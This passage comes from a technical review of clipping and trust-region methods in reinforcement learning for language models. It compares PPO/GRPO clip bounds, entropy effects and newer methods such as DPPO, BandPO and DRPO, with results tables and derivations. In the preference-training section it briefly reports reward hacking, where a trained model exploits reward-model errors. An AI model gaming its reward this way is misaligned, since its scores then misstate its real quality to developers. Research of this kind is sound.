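| No clip | No clip | Fell, but less than with the settings below | No limit from the clip | No limit from the clip |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | Fell less than with the default | 0.075 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Fell (default) | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | Fell most | 0.117 | 0.031 |

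The settings in the top and bottom rows allow the same total variation distance and nearly the same KL divergence, yet one produced the highest entropy and the other the lowest. Raising the lower clip bound tightened the limit on policy change and removing the clip eliminated it, but both increased entropy. Entropy is therefore a poor indicator of how much change a clip range would allow.

The result without a clip fits Park and colleagues' one-step test, in which the upper clip affected entropy more than twice as much as the lower clip did. Removing both should therefore leave entropy higher than under the symmetric range.

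Jin and colleagues also tried one, two and four gradient steps per batch. More steps made entropy fall faster under the default range and rise faster under clip-higher. This would be expected if the clip contributes to the difference, since more steps give it more chances to act. With one step and ratios that start at 1, epsilon-high should make no difference.

Hao and colleagues moved the clip bounds further, with 16 gradient steps per round. Entropy rose throughout training when epsilon-low was 0.1, but fell rapidly to nearly zero when it was 0.2 or more. Changing epsilon-high affected entropy more slowly. Entropy fell at first at every epsilon-high setting, then recovered and kept growing when epsilon-high was large.

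The two papers both report that entropy stays higher when the lower clip bound is closer to 1, but they word it in opposite ways. Jin and colleagues write that raising the lower threshold, $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, reduces entropy collapse. Hao and colleagues write that increasing $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, which lowers that threshold, makes the collapse worse.

### What the bounds do to accuracy

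The effects on accuracy are smaller and less regular. Hao and colleagues changed one setting while keeping the other at its default, and report the following average scores, in percent, on mathematics benchmarks.

| Value | Changing epsilon-high | Changing epsilon-low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| 0.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| 0.5 | 43.7 | 42.5 |
| 0.8 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

They conclude that accuracy is highest when entropy stays in a stable range, and falls when entropy collapses or grows too large. Very high entropy could well hurt accuracy, since a model that samples almost at random seldom reaches a correct answer. But the best score in both columns comes from the default range, and entropy collapsed there too. The table shows that large values of either setting lowered scores by about two points, but it is weaker evidence that stable entropy caused the better scores. In a separate comparison,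 clip-higher at 0.28 scored 44.7, half a point above the default.

Accuracy also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times with each of three settings. They measured its average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem and the share of problems it solved at least once.

| Setting | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
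|---|---|---|
| Both clips at 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| Lower clip off | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| Upper clip off | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing the upper clip hardly changed average accuracy, but the model solved more problems at least once, as one would expect from more varied responses. On one benchmark, MATH500, removing either clip made the results less consistent. The standard deviation of average accuracy across the three runs rose from 2.0 points with both clips to 11.0 without the upper clip and 12.5 without the lower one. With only three runs per setting, one bad run could account for such a spread, but a developer would want the clip to prevent bad runs.

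Park and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of the two bounds on a smaller model and simpler problems. Entropy varied smoothly with the bounds and was closely associated with the share of problems solved at least once, but it had no clear relation to average accuracy.

Entropy is not a reliable guide to accuracy on other tasks either. Jin and colleagues trained models only on mathematics and measured the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training. It was 0.42 on AIME 2024 but −0.89 on a coding benchmark. A developer who adjusts the clip bounds to keep entropy in a desired range therefore still has to check accuracy.

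### Relaxing the bounds for rare tokens only

If the clip mainly restricts rare tokens, a developer could remove it for those tokens and keep it for the rest. Qi and colleagues tried this on the 1.7-billion-parameter model whose clipped tokens they had recorded. They removed one or both clip bounds for tokens with a probability below 0.1 under the policy that sampled them.

| Edge removed for rare tokens | Learning speed | Entropy and stability |
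|---|---|---|
| Upper | Little gain | Entropy stayed high |
| Lower | Much faster at first | Entropy collapsed, and the reward later dropped |
| Both | Fast | Stable; the best result overall |

This result complicates the case for clip-higher. Removing the upper edge for rare tokens is an extreme form of clip-higher, and it preserved entropy, as Yu and colleagues would predict. But the faster learning came from removing the lower edge, which let training suppress unlikely tokens in bad responses more quickly. Removing only the lower edge reduced the policy's entropy. With both edges removed, rare tokens in good responses could become more likely and offset that loss.

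The run that deteriorated was the one without the lower edge, even though removing the upper edge allows a single rare token to cause a much larger TV. A token with probability 0.09 can lose at most 0.09 but could gain up to 0.91. Many small losses, repeated over many rounds, can do more harm than a large gain that is possible but seldom happens.

Both clip bounds stayed in place for tokens with probability 0.1 or above. The lower bound therefore still applied to the likely tokens whose large falls in probability had destabilized Qi and colleagues' test without a clip. This may be why removing both bounds for less likely tokens was safe here, although the two experiments used different models.

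Hao and colleagues tested much cruder settings, an epsilon-high of 5 and an epsilon-low of 0.99, which almost remove the clip for all tokens. GRPO's entropy tended towards collapse, but its average score was 44.9, slightly above the 44.2 it reached with the default range. Setting only epsilon-high or only epsilon-low to 0.8 reduced the score to about 42. The differences are small, but they are consistent with Qi and colleagues' result that loosening one bound can upset a balance that loosening both preserves.

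### Adjusting the range to hold entropy

The best clip bounds depend on the model, the data and the number of steps, and may change during a run. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes ADAPO, which adjusts an asymmetric clip range during training to keep entropy near a target. In the paper's experiments on off-policy data, ADAPO and a related method that modifies the advantages performed best among the methods tried.

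They also prove that clipping bounds the change in entropy at each state:

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,H_{\text{old}} \le H_{\text{new}} \le (1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,H_{\text{old}}.$$

The result is correct if every token's ratio stays within the range. A short argument for the upper limit uses Gibbs' inequality, by which a policy's entropy is never larger than the average surprise computed with another policy's probabilities:

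$$H_{\text{new}} \le -\sum_i p_i^{\text{new}}\log p_i^{\text{old}} \le (1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,H_{\text{old}}.$$

The last step holds because no new probability exceeds $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ times the old one. Exchanging the two policies gives the lower limit.

PPO does not meet this condition. In the earlier two-token example, the policy starts the round at (0.5, 0.5) and can move from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9999, 0.0001) without changing the clipped objective. That move reduces its entropy from 0.67 to 0.001 nats, far below the theorem's lower limit of 0.55 nats for that starting policy.

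Even if the clip range held, entropy could still collapse over a whole run, because the permitted losses compound from round to round. Petrenko and colleagues' theorem limits the size of the entropy change in an ideal case, but it gives no reason for entropy to fall under a symmetric range. Park and colleagues' analysis explains the direction of the change.

ADAPO sets the clip range based on the policy's entropy relative to a target, not on how far the last update moved the policy, so it still does not limit policy change. If entropy is on target, a large update that leaves entropy unchanged will not make the controller adjust the range.

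Numerical precision can also move the effective bounds unintentionally. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16 before computing the ratio. With this rounding, more tokens reached the upper bound and fewer reached the lower one, which puts downward pressure on entropy, as does setting epsilon-low larger than epsilon-high.

Near a probability of 0.0001, BF16 stores log-probabilities in steps of 0.0625, so rounding can shift a token's ratio by about 6% in either direction, nearly the whole gap between 1.2 and 1.28. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding biases the ratio upward, and they attribute the imbalance between the edges to this bias. However, if the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the bias averages only about 0.03% for such a token, so the imbalance they measured probably has other causes as well. Keeping the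 model's outputs in full precision avoids the problem.

### Entropy and divergence are different quantities

Entropy measures how uncertain one policy is, while divergence measures how much two policies differ. Either can change a lot while the other barely changes.

| Update at one state | Entropy before and after (nats) | TV | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.9 and 0.1 exchange probabilities | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.8 | 1.76 |
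| The top token falls from 0.99 to 0.95, and 10,000 others share the rest equally | 0.15 and 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.025 |

In the exchange, the model's ranking of the options reverses, but entropy does not change. In the other update, entropy more than quadruples although only 4% of the probability moves. Entropy can therefore stay stable during training despite large updates and change rapidly despite small ones.

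The entropy experiments show that the bounds influence where probability moves, but not that they limit how far it moves. Yu and colleagues tracked entropy, reward, response length and accuracy. The comparisons by Park, Jin and Hao and their colleagues used entropy and accuracy, and Qi and colleagues judged the relaxed bounds by reward and entropy.

The closest evidence on update size comes from the control tasks, where Wang and colleagues found much larger ratios and KL divergences with epsilon at 0.6 than at 0.2. This suggests that a wider clip range lets the policy move further. But they widened both bounds together, so we can't separate the effect of each. They also used small networks that took many more steps per round than is usual in language model training, so we can't infer how large the effect would be in a language model.

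Park and colleagues' one-step test compares four copies of a language model that differ only in which clips were active. Computing the KL divergence from the old policy to each copy would show how much of an update's size each clip removes. A single step would miss the change that accumulates over a round, so the copies would have to train on the remaining minibatches before the comparison.

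## What happens when the ratio test is replaced

PPO's clip tests whether the sampled token's ratio has left the clip range in the direction its advantage pushes it and, if so, removes the token's gradient. Researchers have replaced both the test and the gradient removal, sometimes one at a time, which helps to show whether problems with clipping come from the ratio itself.

### A pull back towards the old policy

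Wang and colleagues followed their two theorems about PPO with a fix for each, and called the combined method Truly PPO. The first fix, a rollback, reverses the objective's slope outside the permitted region, so an action's own gradient pushes the policy back. The second replaces the ratio test by triggering the rollback when the KL divergence at a state passes a threshold, whatever the sampled ratio is. This is practical in control tasks, where the exact KL is easy to compute. For a language model, computing it would require the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every state.

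Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the ratio and changes only the consequence. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, give its objective for one token as

$$r_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(r_t-1)^2.$$

This is largest at a ratio of $1+\varepsilon$ for a positive advantage and $1-\varepsilon$ for a negative one, the same two edges as PPO's, but the two objectives differ beyond those edges. In the earlier two-token example, with old probabilities of 0.5 and advantages of +1 and −1, the objectives at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ are as follows:

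| New policy | KL from old policy (nats) | Clipped objective | SPO objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.6 | 0.2 | −1.42 |
| (0.9999, 0.0001) | 3.9 | 0.2 | −1.50 |

SPO's objective therefore has a single best policy close to the old one, whereas the clipped objective is flat once the ratio is clipped. SPO still doesn't limit the size of a step. The first step of a round can overshoot, and the gradient from the rest of the batch can outweigh the pull on one token's ratio. That pull is proportional to the size of the advantage, so it vanishes when the advantage is zero. In GRPO, this happens to every response token for a prompt whose responses all earned the same reward.

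The pull can be far too strong for rare tokens. When a token has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 4, a typical extreme in control tasks, the gradient on its log-probability is 56 times its starting size and points the other way. At a ratio of 40, the maximum in the GRPO run described earlier, it is 7,760 times its starting size. A rare language model token can reach that ratio even when its probability changes very little in absolute terms, so the choice of test matters more with this smoother pull than with clipping.

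### Testing probability mass instead of ratios

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) is the divergence-based method that stayed stable in Qi and colleagues' test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It replaces PPO's limit on the ratio with a limit on the estimated divergence between the rollout policy and the current policy. A sampled token loses its gradient if its probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours, as in PPO, and the estimated divergence at that state exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Otherwise it contributes the usual ratio times advantage. If the estimate were $|r_t-1|$, the rule would be the same as PPO's clip.

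Computing the full divergence would require storing about 100,000 probabilities per token, so Qi and colleagues group the vocabulary. The binary version has two groups, the sampled token and everything else. Its TV is simply the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. If that probability goes from $p$ to $q$, its KL is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The top-K version tracks the 20 most likely tokens under the rollout policy, plus the sampled token if it is not among them, and puts all other tokens in one group. Twenty is the most that vLLM, the inference software used in the experiments, returns per token.

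Grouping tokens can make the estimated divergence lower than the true divergence, but never higher. For example, if one token's probability rises by 0.1 and another's in the same group falls by 0.1, the group's total stays the same and the estimate misses both changes. The bound follows from the triangle inequality for TV and from the log-sum inequality for KL. An estimate above $\delta$ therefore proves that the true divergence is above $\delta$, but the true divergence can still exceed $\delta$ when the estimate is below it.

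Unlike PPO's one-draw estimate of TV, the binary estimate can never be too high, but it can still be far too low. In the earlier three-token case, the sampled token stays at 0.5 while another falls from 0.2 to 0.0001. The KL is 1.37 nats, but both binary estimates are zero. Wang and colleagues' second theorem applies to the binary test as it does to the ratio. The top-K version would detect the change in this example.

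A binary TV limit would also be weaker than a ratio limit if both held for every token at a state. Suppose five tokens each fall from 0.2 to almost zero while five others rise from almost zero to 0.2. No probability has changed by more than 0.2, yet TV over the full distribution is close to 1. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, that TV could not exceed 0.1. DPPO's limit is not tighter, so any practical advantage it has must come from which gradients it removes.

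### Which updates the new test releases

The table shows the new probabilities a token can reach before each test removes its gradient, with the settings used in most of Qi and colleagues' large experiments.

| Old probability | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.27 | Binary TV, $\delta = 0.2$ | Binary KL, $\delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.0127 | 0 to 0.21 | 0.00002 to 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.635 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
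| 0.95 | 0.76 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.85 to 0.992 |

Qi and colleagues argue that the clip restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. With a threshold of 0.2, the TV test corrects only the first fault. It allows any token's probability to fall by up to 0.2, while the clip allows a fall of only 20% of the starting probability, which is never more than 0.2. The TV test even allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which they use as an example of what the clip misses. For increases, the TV test is stricter than the clip only when the starting probability is between about 0.74 and 0.8, and then only slightly.

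The KL version does tighten the limit on common tokens. Since both versions outperformed GRPO, the gain probably comes mostly from loosening the limit on rare tokens. This agrees with the experiment in which removing both edges of the clip for rare tokens gave the best result. A sensitivity test also supports this explanation, because TV thresholds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 performed comparably even though the lower two are stricter than the clip for some common tokens.

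### How DPPO performed

The large experiments covered five configurations of Qwen3 models with 8 billion or 30 billion parameters and used four to eight gradient steps per round. In all five, GRPO with clip-higher ended with lower scores than DPPO on the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions. CISPO, which caps the ratio's weight but never removes a gradient, was generally less stable than DPPO.

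Training-inference mismatch best explained the earlier collapses without a clip. Rollout routing replay reduces this mismatch in mixture-of-experts models by recording which subnetworks handled each token during generation and making the trainer use the same ones. In one such model, DPPO without replay outperformed GRPO and CISPO with it, and adding replay improved DPPO further. The clip therefore probably had other disadvantages in these runs besides sensitivity to mismatch.

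Qi and colleagues present the AIME results as curves, but they give exact scores for a preference-training run. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a learned reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares the trained model's answers with a baseline's. They report two win rates, one of which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Model | Learned reward at step 150 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
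|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 59.39% | 69.38% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 36.70 | 77.05% | 72.20% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 51.32 | 80.90% | 79.93% | 2,003 |

By step 450, the learned reward had reached 70.27 with DPPO and 45.24 with GRPO, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval than those from step 150. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model. DPPO optimized the reward faster, but its test did not prevent the policy from drifting too far over the whole run.

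The clip might have done better with more tuning, and a fairer baseline would vary both of its edges. In their sensitivity experiment, Qi and colleagues tried several upper edges for GRPO and found that every DPPO setting beat all of them, but they kept the lower edge fixed, with epsilon-low at 0.2. In their experiment on rare tokens, the faster learning had come from loosening the lower edge. GRPO's entropy was also excessively high in all five large configurations, which suggests that an upper edge of 1.27 was too loose for them.

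None of these experiments measures the divergence an update produced. Like the clip, DPPO's mask can act only after the policy has diverged, and a token's probability can still change after the mask removes its gradient.

### The same test by another route

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, start from a trust region and derive a clip range for each token. Given a token's old probability $p$ and a divergence limit $\delta$, they ask how high and how low its ratio could go in any policy within the limit. The extreme policy changes the token's probability and scales all the others by a common factor, because any other rearrangement would spend divergence without moving the token further. The search over a whole vocabulary thus becomes one equation in the ratio $r$. For KL from old to new it is

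$$p\log\frac{1}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-rp} = \delta.$$

The equation has one solution on each side of 1, and the trainer finds both numerically. They replace 0.8 and 1.2 in PPO's objective.

With $q = rp$, the left-hand side is DPPO's binary KL. BandPO's recommended $\delta$ is also 0.05, so the last column of the earlier table gives its ranges too. The two methods take the old probability from different policies, but given the same old probability, they remove the gradients of exactly the same tokens. The papers share no authors, so BandPO's experiments are a partly independent check on DPPO's test, although each team was evaluating its own method.

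Li, Wang and colleagues compared it with GRPO on four models, taking four gradient steps per round and repeating each experiment three times. The scores are average percentage accuracy on AMC 2023 and the two AIME competitions, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | GRPO, 0.8 to 1.2 | Clip-higher, 0.8 to 1.28 | BandPO | BandPO with a looser limit on likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 37.37 | 39.46 | 40.40 | 39.31 |
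| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.57 | 20.47 | 22.00 | 20.54 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 49.04 | 48.37 | 51.44 | 50.57 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 44.08 | 46.57 | 47.41 | 47.17 |

BandPO had the highest average for every model, but its lead over clip-higher ranges from 0.8 to 3.1 points and depends partly on the threshold. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO scored 20.38 with a threshold of 0.03 and 20.33 with a threshold of 0.10, both just below clip-higher. The BandPO paper recommends 0.05 based on these same benchmarks, but it tested each version of the clip at only one setting.

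The variant in the last column loosens BandPO's limit on likely tokens to match clip-higher's, which tests the other half of Qi and colleagues' criticism. Scores fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This is some evidence that a stricter limit on likely tokens helps, although the effect is small.

BandPO also shows that the clip fraction is a poor guide to what clipping does. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO's overall clip fraction was close to ordinary GRPO's, but it almost never stopped tokens with a probability below 0.2 from becoming more likely. With fixed clipping ranges, these blocked increases made up about 20% of all clipping, and as much as 60% early in GRPO's run. Entropy settled near 0.2 with BandPO and near 0.02 with GRPO.

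Shared weights and momentum can still move a ratio outside the range that *BandPO* describes as strictly confining it. The range does follow strictly from a trust region, but the trainer uses it in PPO's objective, which still becomes flat past the edge of the range.

### Predicting which way the divergence will move

DPPO and BandPO both keep PPO's direction test, which checks whether the sampled token's ratio is moving away from 1. This can be the wrong test when the limit applies to the whole distribution. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes checking whether a token's update would increase the KL at its state.

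Let $\mu_i$ be token $i$'s probability under the rollout policy and $\pi_i$ its current probability. If the logits take a small step that raises sampled token $k$, the KL from the rollout policy to the current one changes at the rate

$$(\pi_k-\mu_k) + \sum_i \pi_i(\mu_i-\pi_i).$$

PPO checks the sign of the first term. The sum accounts for the other tokens, whose probabilities must adjust when one token's probability changes. For a negative advantage, the sign of the whole expression flips.

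Suppose the rollout policy was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the current policy is (0.8, 0.05, 0.15), and a sample of the third token has a positive advantage. DPPO would remove the sample's gradient because the token's probability has already risen. The new test keeps the update because the first term is 0.05 and the sum is −0.155, so raising the third token's probability further would reduce the KL. Most of the added probability would come from the first token, which has risen too far.

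The correction needs the top-K probabilities. Zhou and colleagues prove that the new direction test reduces to the old one when it uses the binary KL and treats the unsampled tokens as one group.

They also measured the effect of real updates in 61 trials. In each trial they generated 1,024 responses, found the tokens whose KL already exceeded 0.15 nats, took one update and measured those tokens' KL again. On average, 1,435 tokens per trial were past the threshold, and the old and new direction tests disagreed on about 82 of them. The KL rose for 36.9% of the disputed tokens that the old test kept and for 34.2% of those that the new test kept.

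The improvement is small, and the new test did better in only 38 of the 61 trials. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. A third of the disputed updates that the new test classed as safe were followed by a rise in KL at the same state, which matters more for the question of a bound. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the prediction covers a token's own gradient, but the actual update combines the gradients of the whole batch. Because tokens share weights, KL can rise at a state even when the mask tests the distribution and correctly predicts the direction of each token's own effect.

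In training, the predictive masks reached higher AIME accuracy than DPPO's top-K version in all four configurations, with models from 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. There is only about one disputed token in every twelve responses, so their visible effect on the accuracy curves is surprising. A very small number of updates caused the collapse in the 1.5-billion-parameter test, so such an effect is possible, but it needs replication. GRPO with clip-higher collapsed in both configurations of the 30-billion-parameter model, which used an 8-bit number format that increases mismatch.

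### Changing the test and the consequence separately

Yao and colleagues combine SPO's pull with DPPO's test. Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO) multiplies SPO's penalty by the token's rollout probability. This small change makes the penalty depend on how much probability has moved instead of on the ratio. When a token is moving away from the rollout policy, its usual gradient is multiplied by

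$$1 - \frac{|\pi_t-\mu_t|}{\delta},$$

where $\pi_t$ and $\mu_t$ are its current and rollout probabilities. The factor shrinks as the token approaches the limit and turns negative beyond it, so the gradient pulls the token back. When the update is already moving the token back, the minus sign becomes a plus and the gradient grows.

The experiments pair each of the two tests with each of the two consequences. Yao and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion to 35 billion parameters in six configurations, two of which used the 8-bit format.

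| Consequence | Test on the ratio | Test on the change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient removed | GRPO: generally unstable, with frequent collapses at 8-bit precision | DPPO: more stable, but often slower and less accurate than DRPO |
| Gradient gradually reversed | SPO: much the same problems as GRPO | DRPO: matched or beat the best baseline in all six configurations |

Replacing the ratio helped both when the method removed gradients and when it added a pull. Adding a pull while keeping the ratio did not fix the instability. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that the ratio, rather than the removal of gradients, caused the instability.

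The comparison is weaker than it looks because Yao and colleagues used the same regularization threshold, 12.5, for both SPO and DRPO. If 12.5 is $\delta$ itself, the factor above can never fall below 0.92, so the gradient never reverses and the pull does not affect the result. If 12.5 is the penalty's coefficient, $1/(2\delta)$, then $\delta$ is 0.04. In either case, the same number limits a relative change in SPO and an absolute one in DRPO, so it is unlikely to suit both, and SPO might have done better with its own setting.

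They also correctly describe DRPO's factor as bounded, unlike SPO's, but the gradient contains the ratio too, which has no such bound. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.004 with an advantage of +1 has a gradient about 39 times its starting size at $\delta = 0.15$. Low-probability tokens are not unusual, since 7.8% of the tokens sampled from the 30-billion-parameter base model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

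Whether training needed a limit depended on the set-up, as it did in the earlier experiments without a clip. The surrogate with neither clip nor penalty performed strongly in some configurations, where adding a clip or mask could make results worse. In three of the six configurations, its accuracy dropped, most clearly on a 4-billion-parameter model, where it fell from 25% to 17%.

Luo and colleagues (2026) take a related approach and penalize the variance of the ratio. The ratios at a state average 1 under the old policy, so their variance is the average of $(r-1)^2$. A state with a variance of 0.04 has a TV of at most 0.1, so the variance does measure policy change, but rare tokens dominate it. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves about 1% of the probability and adds 0.98 to the variance. Yao and colleagues tested a similar penalty by removing the advantage from SPO's penalty, which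 leaves a plain penalty on $(r-1)^2$. Performance fell and training became unstable. The same change harmed DRPO, so the result isn't evidence against ratios in particular.

Three of the four newer methods evaluated here on language models (DPPO, predictive masks and DRPO) come from papers that share three authors, Qi, Zhou and Pang. In the two later papers, DPPO again outperformed GRPO with clip-higher in new configurations, so its advantage is less likely to be an accident of one experiment. But the baseline in both papers used a fixed ratio range of 0.8 to 1.28, so neither tested DPPO against a stronger baseline.

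### Testing prefixes and whole responses

Alternatively, the problem may be applying the ratio to individual tokens rather than the ratio itself, since small changes at each token can multiply over a response.

Developers haven't settled on whether to clip individual tokens or whole responses. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld models use GSPO, which clips whole responses based on the geometric mean of their token ratios, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use GRPO, which clips individual tokens.

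For old-policy responses of a fixed length, the logarithm of GSPO's ratio, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios, is on average the negative of the KL per token. With the lower edge at 0.9997, which Yang and colleagues used, a typical very long response would fall below the range once the KL reached about 0.0003 nats per token. For a 1,000-token response, however, the logarithm's standard deviation at that KL is about 0.0008, more than twice the drop needed to reach the edge. Increases and decreases in token probability also cancel, so the ratio is exactly 1 if half the tokens double in probability and the other half lose half of theirs.

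EPIC, the method of Li, Wu and colleagues, tests each token on the product of all the ratios up to that point. For a prefix ratio $r$ it uses

$$\phi(r) = r - 1 - \log r,$$

which is never negative and whose average under the old policy is exactly the KL between the two policies' distributions over prefixes. The allowance for $\phi$ grows in proportion to the prefix's length $t$. EPIC solves for the smallest and largest prefix ratio within that allowance, then takes the $t$-th root to get a range for the average ratio per token.

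If the allowance were 0.01 nats per token, for example, the first token's ratio could lie between about 0.865 and 1.148. After 1,000 tokens, the geometric mean of the ratios would have to lie between 0.989 and 1.0026. A good response whose tokens all had a ratio of 1.01 would therefore lose gradients in its later part, although 1.01 is well inside GRPO's range.

The exact match with KL holds only for the average over all prefixes. That average weights each prefix by its probability under the old policy, which is tiny for any particular 1,000-token prefix. EPIC instead uses the $t$-th root of this probability to set the limit for each sampled prefix. This gives usable limits, but it does not follow from the KL constraint. EPIC's objective then clips the sampled prefixes, so, like PPO, it cannot hold a policy inside the range.

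In strongly off-policy training of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, EPIC outperformed GSPO by 6.50 percentage points. Its average over four mathematics benchmarks was competitive with methods that use routing replay, and it used 77.5% to 93.0% less memory in the main control process. These accuracy and memory results do not measure how far each update moved the policy.

Trust Region Masking discards a whole response if the KL at any token is too high, so it is more likely to discard longer responses. If only about one token in 11,500 exceeded the threshold, independently of the others, the mask would accept 70% of 4,096-token responses and 84% of responses half as long. This could shift the training data towards short responses.

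### Checking the step itself

All these replacements act on the loss before the optimizer moves the weights, whereas TRPO checks the proposed step. TRPO chooses a direction using the gradient and the curvature of the KL, and scales the step so that an approximation of the mean KL reaches the limit. It then runs a line search, which measures the actual mean KL and the surrogate at the proposed weights and shrinks the step until the KL is within the limit and the surrogate has improved. TRPO therefore rejects a step that moves the policy too far, whether the cause is another token's gradient or an overlarge step size.

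This check bounds the mean KL over the states in the batch for each accepted step. The KL at a single state can still be much larger, as Ilyas and colleagues found, and the check doesn't cover states outside the batch. The early-stopping rule in control tasks also measures the policy, but it keeps the step that crossed the threshold.

The curvature calculation takes most of the extra compute in TRPO for a large model, but checking the size of a step doesn't require it. A trainer could take an ordinary optimizer step, estimate the KL from the top 20 tokens at each position, and restore the earlier weights if the estimate were too high. That estimate is a lower bound, so it could miss changes among the other tokens. Restoring the weights would require a spare copy of them and of the optimizer's state, and each estimate would require another pass over the data. According to Qi and colleagues,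 recomputing the old policy's probabilities takes up about 25% of training, and a single check at the end of each round should take roughly as much.
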